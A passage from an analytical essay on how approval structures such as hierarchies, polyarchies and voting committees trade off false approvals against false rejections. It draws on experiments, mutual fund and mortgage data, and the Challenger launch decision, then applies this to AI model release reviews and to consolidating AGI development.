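Li and Hai used the same votes to test whether a committee can improve its decisions by choosing k, the number of approvals it requires, instead of relying on a majority. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items, chose a rule for each committee, and tested the rule on the other half. They scored the rules by

100 × (share of good items rejected + κ × share of bad items approved),

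where κ plays the same role as β in Sah and Stiglitz's formula. It rises with the cost of a false approval and with the share of bad projects. For example, a committee that rejects 30% of good items and approves 10% of bad ones scores 40 if κ is 1 and 70 if κ is 4. Li and Hai averaged the results over five values of κ from 0.25 to 4, and over committees of three to nine members.

| How the committee chose its rule | Average loss |
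|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Error rates and costs, assuming independent mistakes | 52.50 |
| Error rates and costs, with measured correlations | 50.77 |

Rejecting everything would score 100. An organization that ignored the models and chose between accepting and rejecting everything for each value of κ would average 75. So majority voting was a real improvement on having no reviewers, but the committees still made many costly mistakes even with the best rule.

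Most of the improvement came from taking error rates and costs into account, which a majority vote does not do. This step reduced the loss by 7.75 points. Accounting for correlation reduced it by a further 1.73 points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33), about 18% of the total gain. The gain depended on using different models. Committees made up of repeated answers from one model improved on a majority vote by only about 2%, while the other committees improved by about 20%.

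The results support Sah and Stiglitz's advice to choose k by how serious and how frequent the two mistakes are. They also show that assuming independence harms predictions more than it harms the choice of a rule. Li and Hai's predictions of each committee's loss explained 84% of the variation when they assumed independence and 97% when they used the measured correlations. The two methods led to different rules in 41% of cases, but the average loss differed little.

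This reassurance may not extend to decisions with very high stakes, because the largest κ tested was 4. Li and Hai's own model implies that correlation has much more influence on the best rule when a false approval is ten times as bad as a false rejection, and the imbalance could be even greater for the release of a dangerous AI model.

### Combining people with a machine

If people tend to make the same mistakes and machines make different ones, a mixed panel could do better than one made up only of people or only of machines. *The hybrid confirmation tree* tests a simple version of such a panel. A person and an AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their verdict stands, and if they disagree, another person decides.

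This is a two-of-three vote in which a machine takes one seat and the last person votes only when needed. Suppose that each person is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and their mistakes are independent. The tree's accuracy minus that of a majority vote among three people is then

2h(1 − h)(m − h),

so the tree is more accurate exactly when the machine is more accurate than a person. With people who are right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 85% of the time, the tree is right 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% for three people. It needs 1.29 human judgments per case on average, while three people who stop voting once two agree need 2.32.

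With people who are right 80% of the time, the tree beats both the machine alone and the three-person vote only if the machine's accuracy is between 80% and about 94%. Above that range, the machine does better alone. Correlated errors change the range. If the people often make the same mistakes but the machine makes different ones, the tree can beat the three-person vote even if the machine is less accurate than they are. If the machine also makes the people's mistakes, the range can disappear.

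The paper then applies the tree to six published datasets: two of skin cancer diagnoses, two of geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. Studies of human and AI teams usually report worse results. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which the paper cites, found that such teams often perform worse than their better member. In many of those teams, people saw the machine's advice, and people sometimes follow such advice when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right. The tree avoids this by collecting the initial human verdict and the machine's verdict separately.

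Overall accuracy is a poor guide when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, but an organization can adjust the machine's threshold to make the worse kind rarer. Suppose loan officers approve 80% of good applications and 30% of bad ones. With a machine that has the same error rates, the tree approves 89.6% of good applications and 21.6% of bad ones. With a stricter machine that approves 60% of good applications and 10% of bad ones, the tree approves 83.2% and 13.2%. Two officers in a hierarchy would approve only 9% of bad applications, but would reject far more good ones.

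The tree ensures that at least one person supports every final decision, but if that person and the machine both approve a bad project, nobody else looks at it. The test also combined judgments that people had already made for other purposes. They did not know that a machine or a colleague might check their work, so the results leave out the loss of care that may have occurred in the Danish pairs.

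### Applying the results to model releases

None of these experiments tested decisions to release a frontier AI model, and their tasks differed from such decisions in ways that could change the results. The Danish participants had a few dollars at stake, and the language models' verdicts had no consequences. No reviewer was under pressure to meet a launch date or stood to gain from approving a bad item. Reviewers may pay closer attention to a release decision than to red circles, but they also have stronger reasons to approve a release.

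The researchers also had many items whose right answers they knew. Li and Hai used about 200 items for each task, about half of them bad, to estimate error rates and correlations. An AI developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, and may wait a long time to learn whether a released model was safe. It could test its reviewers on models with planted faults, as Li and Hai did with programs and mathematics, but reviewers who catch those faults may still all miss the kinds that nobody thought to plant.

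## Records of real decisions in funds, banks and shuttle launches

Fund managers, loan officers and launch officials have far more at stake than laboratory participants, and their organizations keep records. But those records rarely show how rejected projects would have performed. Investment funds are an exception, because a stock has a market price whether or not a particular fund buys it.

### How 609 mutual funds chose stocks

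A mutual fund pools money from many investors and buys assets with it. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) studied 609 American mutual funds that invested mainly in stocks. The funds managed $1.6 trillion and made 153,457 decisions to buy a stock between late 2004 and early 2007.

Csaszar learned how each fund made decisions from one-page profiles by Morningstar, a research company whose analysts meet fund managers. He and an assistant classified the funds separately and agreed on 96% of them. They recorded a single reviewer if the profile named one manager, with or without subordinates. They recorded a polyarchy if each manager invested a separate part of the portfolio. In one such fund, three firms picked ten stocks each. They recorded a rule of unanimity, which has the same effect as a hierarchy, if several managers ran the whole portfolio together.

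The weak point is Csaszar's assumption that managers decided unanimously whenever a profile named several of them and didn't describe how they worked together. He put one fund in this group because its profile named two managers and described what "they" looked for in a stock. Some of these funds may have let a majority or a senior partner decide.

Csaszar counted a stock as good if its return over the next quarter at least matched the average for the stocks the fund could have bought. He took these to be the stocks the fund had held at any point in the past seven quarters. He measured false approvals by adding up the losses on the bad stocks a fund bought, and false rejections by adding up the gains on the good stocks it didn't buy. He compared each total with those of 100,000 random portfolios containing the same number of stocks from the same list. A score of 0 means that a fund did as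 well as the average random portfolio, and a score of 1 means its total was one standard deviation worse.

| How the fund decides | Funds | Stocks bought per quarter | False rejection score | False approval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All managers must agree | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| One manager | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Several managers, each deciding alone | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

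The pattern matches Sah and Stiglitz's central result. Csaszar found that managers who decided alone bought significantly more stocks than managers who had to agree, even after he adjusted for market risk, investment style, and the size of the fund and its parent company. He puts the difference at 30% to 50%, but his reported coefficients, which are for the natural logarithm of stocks bought, imply at least 72%.

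The polyarchies scored 0.15 to 0.17 lower than the unanimous funds on false rejections and 0.15 to 0.18 higher on false approvals. Both differences were statistically significant, but structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either score. Funds with one manager fell in between on both scores, though Csaszar found no statistically significant difference between them and the unanimous funds.

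He estimates that lowering the false rejection score by 0.15 would raise a 10% annual return to 11.3%. The polyarchies didn't earn this extra return, because their larger losses on bad stocks cancelled it out. In every group the two scores add up to about zero, so no structure picked better stocks than chance would have. This agrees with the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all available information. The fund data can therefore show how structure reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other, but not which structure makes better decisions.

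### What the fund scores measure

Csaszar's scores measure the size of mistakes as well as their number. Suppose six stocks return −5%, −2%, −1%, 1%, 3% and 4%, and two funds each buy three of them. The first fund buys the stocks that return −5%, 3% and 4%, and the second buys those that return −2%, 1% and 3%. Each fund has bought one losing stock and missed one winning stock, and each fund's three returns add up to 2%. But the first fund's losing stock fell 5% and the winning stock it missed rose only 1%, while the second fund's losing stock fell 2% and the winning stock it missed rose 4%. On Csaszar's scores, the first fund resembles a polyarchy and the second a hierarchy.

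Csaszar compares each fund with random portfolios of the same size. At a fixed size, a fund that buys one more bad stock must also miss one more good one, so the two scores would always be the same if every mistake counted equally. The scores can move in opposite directions only because some gains and losses are bigger than others. Given their scores, the polyarchies must have bought stocks with larger swings, up and down, than the unanimous funds did.

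Structure could still be the cause, because a unanimity rule will keep out many volatile stocks if those are the ones managers disagree about most. But managers who each run part of a portfolio may take more risk because they expect the other parts to balance it. The number of purchases also has another possible explanation, because a fund that asks three firms to pick ten stocks each will buy many stocks however strict the firms are.

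Csaszar's results held up when he used his assistant's classification and when he defined the available stocks more broadly. The difference in the number of stocks also appeared when he measured the size of the whole portfolio. He found no effect of structure on mistakes in selling. Managers told him they deliberate over purchases but often sell semi-automatically, for example when a price falls to a preset level. The lack of an effect on selling supports his view that the approval process explains his other results, because many other differences between funds would affect sales as well.

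However, fund companies choose both their structures and their managers. Csaszar observed each fund's structure only once, in December 2007, so he couldn't see what happened when a fund changed its structure. He argues that funds have no reason to prefer one mistake to the other, because missing a dollar of gains hurts performance as much as losing a dollar. That is true of returns but not of risk. A company that wants a steady fund might tell its managers to avoid volatile stocks and also require them to agree.

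### Why a lead manager is not a second approval

Another study of funds did find a difference in returns. Xia (2022), in *Essays on Mutual Fund Performance and Predictability*, reports work with Saurin Patel and Sergei Sarkissian that compared team-run American stock funds with a lead manager to those whose managers had equal standing. Funds with a lead manager earned 0.75 percentage points a year less, after adjusting for five common influences on stock returns. They also held less concentrated portfolios and took less company-specific risk. The researchers interpret this as a sign that these funds were worse at selecting stocks, and conclude that a horizontal structure works better under uncertainty.

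A lead manager is not a chain of required approvals, so this result may not be evidence against hierarchy. A purchase needs only one approval if the lead manager can buy a stock over colleagues' objections, but several if a team of equals buys only what everyone supports. Under Csaszar's rules, a manager with subordinates counts as a single reviewer, while a team of equals usually counts as unanimous. So where lead managers decide alone, the funds that Xia calls vertical require fewer approvals than many of the horizontal ones.

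The lower returns therefore aren't evidence against requiring several approvals, and may even be evidence for it. They may also reflect how companies assign managers. For example, a company might appoint a lead manager because the rest of the team is inexperienced, in which case the fund might have done worse under any structure.

### A required second approval for mortgages

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) studies a clear case of approvals in series. A major European bank received 76,372 mortgage applications between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers could approve the safer applications on their own, but the riskier 11% also needed a risk manager's consent. The bank's computer system determined which applications needed this second approval, using the applicant's credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the value of the property. In May 2009 the bank changed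 the cutoff so that more applications needed a second approval.

Berg compared applications just on either side of the line, and applications from before and after it moved. By both methods, he found that involving a risk manager reduced defaults by more than half. Before May 2009, for instance, the bank required a second approval only if a loan exceeded the value of the property. Among applicants in two of the better credit rating classes, 5.26% of loans below this limit defaulted within two years, compared with 1.77% of loans above it. Without the extra review, one would expect the larger loans to default more often.

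This is stronger evidence than the fund data, because the rule changed while Berg was observing the bank. Defaults fell suddenly only for the kinds of loan the new rule covered.

The bank's two reviewers also had different motives. Loan officers earned more by making more loans, while risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame for defaults. In Sah and Stiglitz's models, all reviewers want the same thing, but the bank's results combine the effect of a second opinion with that of a reviewer who had no stake in the number of loans. A second loan officer paid by volume might have prevented far fewer defaults.

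Some loan officers changed the figures they had entered so that an application would no longer need a risk manager's approval. Berg had the original entries, so he could account for this, and he still found the reduction in defaults. But the changes show that reviewers may try to avoid a required approval if they control the information that triggers it.

The risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw, and their refusals also had a cost. Suppose that 5% of risky loans would default without a second review and 2.5% with one, and that the review affects only who gets a loan. Out of 100 applications, the managers approve 80, and two of those loans default. The 20 refused applications then include three that would have defaulted and 17 that would not. The bank gains from these refusals only if a default costs it more than about 5.7 times what it earns on a good loan.

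### How bank reviewers change with their role

If a reviewer's role affects how they judge, a bank can't assume that its loan officers will keep their old error rates after a reorganization. Christensen and Knudsen (2020), in *Division of roles and endogenous specialization*, examined this with a case study of bank employees who screened loan applications. In their model, employees learn from experience, and their roles determine how they interact. They fitted the model to the bank's data and found that different role structures led employees to specialize in different ways, as seen in their screening functions.

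The earlier example of two loan officers suggests how this could happen. Half of the applications that the first officer sees are good, compared with 73% of those that reach the second. After some years, the first officer will have learned from a sample that includes many hopeless applications, while the second will have learned from mostly sound ones and some bad ones that look sound.

Christensen and Knudsen's evidence comes from one bank and a model fitted to its data. It shows that learning in different roles can explain why the employees judged differently, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as the bank assigning different roles to people who already differed.

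*The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) reports a randomized trial in which a bank introduced a computerized credit score. When scores were available, the bank's credit committees put more effort into applications that were difficult to evaluate and got through more of them. So a computerized score does not always make human reviewers careless, although the laboratory pairs judged less well when a partner was also checking.

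### Heimann's account of NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had impaired the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The decision to launch was a false approval, and unlike the losses from a bad loan, the harm it caused could not be repaired.

In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), the political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann asked how far NASA's organization was responsible for the accident. He started from Martin Landau's argument that government can be more reliable if its offices duplicate each other's work, since one office can succeed where another fails. He extended this argument to cover both kinds of mistake.

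Adding a second office to approve shuttle launches protects astronauts only if that office can stop a launch. When the offices are in series, both must consent, so the second office makes unsafe launches less likely, but also safe ones. When they are in parallel, either can authorize a launch, so the second office makes both kinds more likely.

Politicians tell agencies not to hold back valuable technology, but also expect them to prevent major accidents. Heimann's *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies* compares how these incentives shifted at NASA and at the Food and Drug Administration, which was under pressure to make new AIDS drugs available.

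By 1986 NASA had strong reasons to avoid delays. It had flown 24 shuttle missions in less than five years and was aiming for 24 a year. It had also begun to treat shuttle flights as routine. Because managers expected routine flights to need less checking, several safety, reliability and quality offices lost some capacity.

Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, later recalled that repeated delays had frustrated the officials overseeing launches. Earlier in January 1986, they had gone ahead with a countdown despite a poor forecast, then had to call it off because of the weather. He sensed that this had made them feel almost foolish. Aldrich firmly denies that media criticism pushed NASA into launching Challenger.

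### Did the sign-offs work as independent checks?

Formally, a shuttle launch needed approval from four levels in series. The contractors certified their equipment, and then project managers at NASA's centres, the programme's managers in Houston and officials at headquarters each had to agree. If each level independently let through one unsafe launch in ten, only one unsafe launch in 10,000 would get past all four. But if the upper three relied entirely on the first level's report, one in ten would get through.

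The Challenger decision was much closer to the second case. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the cold could weaken the seals. Thiokol's managers first recommended waiting, but reversed their recommendation after officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, challenged it. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*, the engineers testified that they had all been concerned, but their objections did not reach NASA's senior officials. The levels above Marshall therefore received only Thiokol's final recommendation, which was to launch.

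Thiokol's engineers also testified that NASA seemed to want proof that the launch was unsafe, whereas earlier reviews had required the engineers to prove that a launch was safe. This change would lower the threshold for approval even if all the same signatures were still required.

NASA also placed a formal constraint on further launches after a serious seal problem on a flight in April 1985, but the same manager could impose and lift it, so it added no second reviewer. AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018) quotes the finding of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, that one person had both imposed the constraint and regularly waived it. That person was Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall. He waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last, and the commission found that the senior officials above him didn't know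 about the constraint or the waivers.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which investigated the loss of another shuttle in 2003, described how NASA organized its safety work before 1986. The agency typically treated safety, reliability and quality assurance as one function, and its engineers worked closely with contractors on it. Close collaboration helps people share what they know, but it also makes them more likely to share mistaken assumptions.

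Heimann's theory concerns which approvals an agency requires. The Challenger launch shows that the approvals must also be informed and independent. A fifth level that received the same reports as the other four would probably have approved the launch too.

### Other explanations of the Challenger decision

According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997), engineers and managers repeatedly found damage to the seals after flights, analysed it and judged it acceptable. Damage that would once have alarmed them gradually came to seem normal, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. She disputes the common view that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

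NASA's history of the Marshall center gives some support to this view. *The Challenger Accident* recounts that several Marshall engineers worried about the joints' design early in the boosters' development, which began in 1973. After improvements, reviews and many successful tests, senior managers and engineers concluded that the joints were safe to fly. If Vaughan is right, the reviewers made highly correlated errors because they had learned from the same history, and adding more reviewers with that history would have given little protection.

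Harry Jones, a NASA researcher, blames the Challenger disaster on missing information. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, he writes that managers stopped estimating the danger of the Apollo moon programme because they feared the alarming results would worry the public. The shuttle's designers then accepted a high risk without knowing how high it was. If he is right, even independent reviewers would have been judging launches without the most important number, the estimated risk.

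After the Challenger accident, NASA began to experiment with probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates how likely various failures are. Benjamin Buchbinder, the manager of NASA's risk programme, says in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* that this analysis can detect common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Cold weather, for example, can stiffen a seal and its backup on the same morning. Correlated errors among reviewers create the same problem for an approval structure.

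Slater and Pomeroy (2024), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, object to explanations that rely on a single cause, including the normalization of deviance. They map the hierarchy of NASA and its contractors, and how decisions passed through it, using two methods for analysing accidents as failures of a whole system.

These explanations are compatible, and a single launch can't show how much each factor mattered. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a second case, but it also fits several of the explanations. A piece of foam had struck Columbia during launch, and engineers asked for satellite images to assess the damage. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that managers refused the request because they had concluded, without adequate data, that the damage could wait for repair after landing. The upper level of the hierarchy knew that engineers were concerned but turned down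 the information needed to judge whether they were right. Heimann (2005) argues in *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* that organizations in charge of dangerous technologies can become trapped in such "cycles of failure".

### Frequent decisions and rare ones

Fund managers can sell a stock they regret buying, and they learn within months how both their purchases and the stocks they passed over have performed. The European bank had to wait up to two years to see which mortgages defaulted, and it never learned which refused applicants would have repaid. In both cases, researchers could estimate the effect of structure from tens of thousands of decisions.

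NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost a shuttle on two, or about one in 68. If every mission had carried that risk, the chance of 24 successes in a row, as NASA had before Challenger, would have been about 70%. That record was therefore weak evidence that NASA's launch approvals were sound. It was also misleading, because a dangerous launch that happened to succeed looked like a correct decision.

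Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning implies that a launch should need very strong approval. A safe shuttle that stays on the ground can usually fly a few days later, so a false rejection does little harm compared with the loss of a crew. But NASA felt the effects of each delay immediately, while the danger from the seals stayed hidden until the accident. Officials who adjusted their standards to recent experience would have become more willing to launch.

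Launch records also can't show whether a change of structure has worked. Suppose NASA had added an approval step that halved the risk of losing a shuttle. It would have needed roughly 3,000 launches under each structure to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

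## What the models predict for one AGI project or several

In the AI version of these models, a "project" is a decision to train an AI system, use it inside the company or release it. A false approval lets through an unsafe system, meaning one whose expected harm to everyone, including people who never chose to use it, exceeds its expected benefits.

An unsafe model can do harm before its release if its developer gives it access to important systems or a thief copies it. Suppose a model must pass one reviewer before training, another before internal use and a third before release, and each independently approves 30% of unsafe models. An unsafe model then has a 2.7% chance of reaching the public but a 9% chance of reaching the developer's own staff, because only two of the three reviews happen before internal use.

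### The most optimistic developer

Several AI developers together form a polyarchy, because any one of them can release a dangerous kind of model without the others' consent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the resulting problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider several agents who could each take a step that affects everyone. All the agents want what is best for everyone, but each acts on their own estimate of the step's value. The step therefore happens whenever the most optimistic agent favours it, even if all the others think it harmful. One example in the paper is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, as many other people could have done. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

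Suppose the step's true value is V*, which is negative, and each agent's estimate adds an independent random error to it. If F(e) is the probability that an error is no larger than e, one agent wrongly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and at least one of N agents acts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

This is also the approval rate of a polyarchy with N reviewers, so the unilateralist's curse is the same as the polyarchy's tendency towards false approval. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the step's true value is −1, a single agent would take it 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50%.

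Agents who know about the curse can reduce it by becoming stricter, as Sah and Stiglitz's competing firms do. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stricter they should be when the steps are worth zero on average and their values vary as much as the agents' errors. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but each of two agents should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four for at least 1. At that threshold, four agents would take a step worth −1 only about 9% of the time. Real developers might not adjust this way, since the Danish participants in polyarchies with random order did not become stricter.

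Without merging, developers could also show each other their evidence before any of them acts. Bostrom and colleagues warn that sharing information takes time, that the information may itself be dangerous, and that people often still disagree after discussing all the obvious facts.

The opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse arises when any one agent can block an action, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. A consolidated project that gave many offices a veto would replace the curse with this problem. If fifteen independent reviewers all had to approve a model, and each approved 80% of safe models, only 3.5% of safe models would pass.

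As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents would become less willing to act or block alone. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that they concede the historical record does not clearly support this principle. For example, Xerox acted alone when it successfully backed the photocopier. The case for restraint is stronger where one false approval could do more harm than many false rejections, which supporters of restraint believe is true of AGI.

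### One shared decision or several separate risks

The curse applies when developers judge the same thing, such as whether it is safe to publish a model with a certain ability. But five developers may also build five different models, each with its own chance of being unsafe. A commenter on Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argued that these separate risks are a reason to have fewer projects even if no developer is too optimistic. If each model had a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe that no reviewer could detect, and the models' faults were unrelated, the chance that at least one of the five would cause a catastrophe would be about 23%.

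Pooling everyone's judgment reduces the unilateralist's curse, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a fault nobody can see. That risk falls only if developers build fewer models or safer ones. A merger therefore reduces it if the merged project trains fewer models than the separate projects would have. If it trains five, the risk is still 23%. The risk would be closer to 5% if all five came from similar training methods, because they would then tend to be all safe or all unsafe.

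The main reply is that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of succeeding. With five projects, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds but only a 1% chance that they all do.

The disagreement is about which of these two figures matters. If one aligned AI can protect people from everyone else's misaligned AI, the projects work like relays in parallel, and a single success is enough. If one misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe that no aligned AI can prevent, they work like relays in series, and every project has to succeed. The commenter took the second view, because attack seems easier than defence with technologies such as engineered pandemics. Others thought one responsible developer could change the situation for everyone, for example by sharing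 a working method or producing convincing evidence of the danger. But a developer that shares its methods gives up trade secrets, and the second view could become more plausible once AI can design new weapons.

### A merger in numbers

Suppose five developers each have three reviewers in a hierarchy, and all five judge the same kind of model. This example illustrates the arithmetic using the loan officers' rates of 80% and 30%, which are not estimates for people or AI systems that review AI models.

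If the reviewers err independently, each developer approves 51% of safe models (0.8³) and 2.7% of unsafe ones (0.3³). The chance that at least one of the five developers approves is 97% for a safe model and 12.8% for an unsafe one. A merged project that put all fifteen reviewers on one committee and required ten votes would approve 94% of safe models and 0.4% of unsafe ones.

The table also shows what happens if the reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.6, about the average that Li and Hai measured between AI models from different families.

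| Arrangement | Safe approved, independent errors | Unsafe approved, independent errors | Safe approved, correlation 0.6 | Unsafe approved, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, three layers each | 97% | 12.8% | 85% | 26% |
| One project, three layers | 51% | 2.7% | 63% | 12% |
| One project, ten votes of fifteen | 94% | 0.4% | 78% | 18% |
| One project, one reviewer | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |

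The five developers approve about 35 times as many unsafe models as the committee does when errors are independent, and about one and a half times as many when errors are correlated. Stricter voting under correlated errors would not restore the protection the committee has under independent ones. Even if all fifteen reviewers had to approve a model, about 2.7% of unsafe models would pass, and the committee would reject more than 60% of safe ones.

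The committee's advantage comes from how it counts votes. With five separate developers, a model passes if all three reviewers at any one company approve it, even if the other twelve object. The developers could get the committee's results without merging if they agreed to let all fifteen reviewers vote on every model and to obey the outcome. If approval required nine votes instead of ten and reviewers erred independently, the committee would approve 98% of safe models and 1.5% of unsafe ones, doing better than the five separate developers on both counts.

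A government could also consolidate by closing four of the five developers, which would leave only three reviewers. The remaining developer would approve fewer unsafe models than the five did, but it would hold back almost half of the safe ones, and no other developer could review those again.

### Trying again inside one project

A merger removes other developers' chances to approve an unsafe model, but a single project can recreate those chances by reviewing the same model repeatedly. Suppose a project with three layers rejects an unsafe model, and its managers resubmit it to reviewers who judge it afresh. If the model has a 2.7% chance of passing each review, the chance that it has passed after five attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.027)⁵, or 12.8%, the same as with five developers. After 26 attempts, the chance is more than 50%.

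Resubmission is harmless if the developer has fixed the fault. But a team could also improve its chances of approval without making the model safer, for example by adjusting it until it passes a particular test or by waiting for a sceptical reviewer to leave. Each attempt then gives an unsafe model another chance to pass, much as a rejected loan applicant can try another bank.

A committee that requires ten of fifteen votes is less vulnerable to repeated attempts, because five independent attempts would raise its false approvals only from 0.4% to 1.8%. The project could also record each refusal and require evidence of a specific repair before anyone reviews the model again, but this works only if the people who want the release cannot waive the rule. One organization can enforce such a rule more easily than five rivals, who may not know what the others have refused.

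### One owner, one decision-maker

Consolidating AGI development into one project need not add any required approvals. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a project backed by the United States government could become the only one even if the government took over no companies. The Defense Production Act, read literally, appears to let the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. The government could use this power to monopolize the computing resources that frontier training requires. Experts disagree about how likely this is and whether it would be feasible without the support of Congress or the courts. Such a measure would leave one developer without giving it a second reviewer. The paper also warns that a project that isn't cautious and secure enough could damage national security.

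Some American officials have compared developing advanced AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), a congressional advisory commission recommended a similar programme for AI in 2024, and the energy secretary described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons also compares the heads of leading AI companies, who individually make highly consequential decisions to release models, with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

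If the heads of five AI companies each decided alone, and each approved 30% of unsafe models, 83% of unsafe models would get approval from at least one of them. Merging the companies under one such head would reduce this to 30%. But if each company had required three independent approvals, merging them under one head who decided alone would raise the figure from 12.8% to 30%. The merged project would need at least two independent approvals to do better than those five companies. Requiring two would let through 9% of unsafe models.

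A formal requirement may also weaken after the merger, because a single director could pressure every reviewer. Forethought similarly argues that a single project could adopt checks and balances on its power, but that these would be a matter of policy. The project could therefore abandon them more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

### Harm to outsiders

The example has so far ignored that a false approval may be much worse than a false rejection. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model harms society 100 times as much as releasing a safe one benefits it. With two 80%/30% reviewers, a polyarchy then does better than a hierarchy only if more than 99.2% of the submitted models are safe. This threshold comes from the basic model's profit condition, which requires the odds that a submitted AI model is safe to exceed 100 × 0.21/0.16, or about 131 to 1.

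The three layers inside each developer make independent developers easier to justify. At the same stakes, five such developers do better than one if more than 95.6% of models are safe, but they do better than the committee that requires ten votes only if more than 99.7% are safe. If 90% were safe, the committee would produce a net gain of about 81 units per 100 models, where a unit is the gain from one safe release. The five developers would produce a net loss of about 40 units, so approving nothing would be better than letting them decide separately.

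These figures suppose that each reviewer's error rates stay fixed. In practice, developers choose their own standards, and they may not bear most of the harm they cause. If a safe release gains G and an unsafe one loses L, someone who counts all the gains and losses should approve a model only if the probability that it is safe exceeds

L / (L + G).

When L is 100 times G, this threshold is 99%. If a developer received the whole gain but bore only 1% of the harm, its possible loss would equal its possible gain, and it would approve any model it considered more than 50% likely to be safe. So it might release a model that it considered 60% likely to be safe, even if its reviewers assessed the risk with perfect accuracy. Economists call the part of the harm that falls on others an externality.

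The developer's share of the benefits matters too. A developer that received 1% of the gain and bore 1% of the loss would again want 99% confidence. But a developer that receives a larger share of the benefits than it bears of the harm would settle for too little confidence. This may happen if a release brings in large revenues and an accident would cost far more than the company is worth.

Competition can lower standards further. Suppose the developer that bears 1% of the harm believes there is an 80% chance that a rival will release a similar model and cause the same damage anyway. Holding back would then prevent only a fifth of the expected harm, but the developer would still lose the revenue. It would approve a model it thought only 17% likely to be safe. Sah and Stiglitz's competing firms do not have these incentives, since they bear their own losses and cannot lose a market by waiting.

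A merger would remove the second problem among the companies that merged, because they could no longer blame a release on each other. It would not make the merged project bear more of the harm to the public. A government owner might care more about its own citizens than a company does, but it could still ignore harm to people abroad. It might also value military advantage enough to accept risks that a company would refuse.

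### Who runs the project

With one project, much depends on one set of managers. Sah reports a result that he and Stiglitz proved about organizations whose managers choose their successors. Good managers are more likely than bad ones to choose good successors. When a few managers make most of the appointments, each good or bad manager has a large effect on the whole organization, so the quality of management varies more than if many managers each made a few. If each extra good manager adds less than the one before, this greater variation also lowers the organization's average output.

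Sah makes a similar argument about governments, comparing their leaders to people who manage shares of a country's wealth. If every manager comes from the same pool, concentrating the wealth under one manager leaves the expected return unchanged but makes returns more volatile. A very bad result can also do lasting damage, because a country that falls below some level of wealth may take a long time to recover. Sah considers the objection that a centralized system will select its few leaders more carefully. He accepts that selection by merit is better than bribery or nepotism, but thinks candidates learn how to pass the selection process, and that nobody can fully foresee which qualities leaders will need.

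This argument applies less well to unsafe models than to wealth, because four careful developers cannot make up for a catastrophe caused by a fifth in the way that one manager's good returns can make up for another's losses. Suppose that 70% of possible leaders are careful and require three independent approvals, while the rest are careless and decide alone. A single project would approve either 2.7% or 30% of unsafe models, depending on its leader, or about 11% on average. With five independently chosen leaders, the chance that at least one was careless would be 83%, and at least one developer would approve about 44% of unsafe models.

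In this example, one project is therefore safer on average, but its safety depends entirely on one appointment. This disadvantage may grow over time if a careless leader appoints careless successors. Their carelessness would also be harder to notice without a more careful rival to compare the project with.

### Rivals abroad and the cost of delay

A consolidated project in the United States or the West would still face developers in China. If a foreign developer with three layers of review joins the five in the example, the six together approve 15% of unsafe models. Merging the five into one project with three layers reduces this to 5%. But if the foreign developer responds by cutting its own layers from three to one, the figure rises to 32%, more than twice the 15% before the merger.

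Forethought considers it plausible that a Western merger would prompt China to centralize and speed up as well. It expects racing between Western developers to decrease, although teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could have slowed the separate companies anyway. A merger would also remove some safety benefits of competition. Rivals scrutinize each other's systems, and they have reasons to publish safety research and, if customers can tell the difference, to build safer products.

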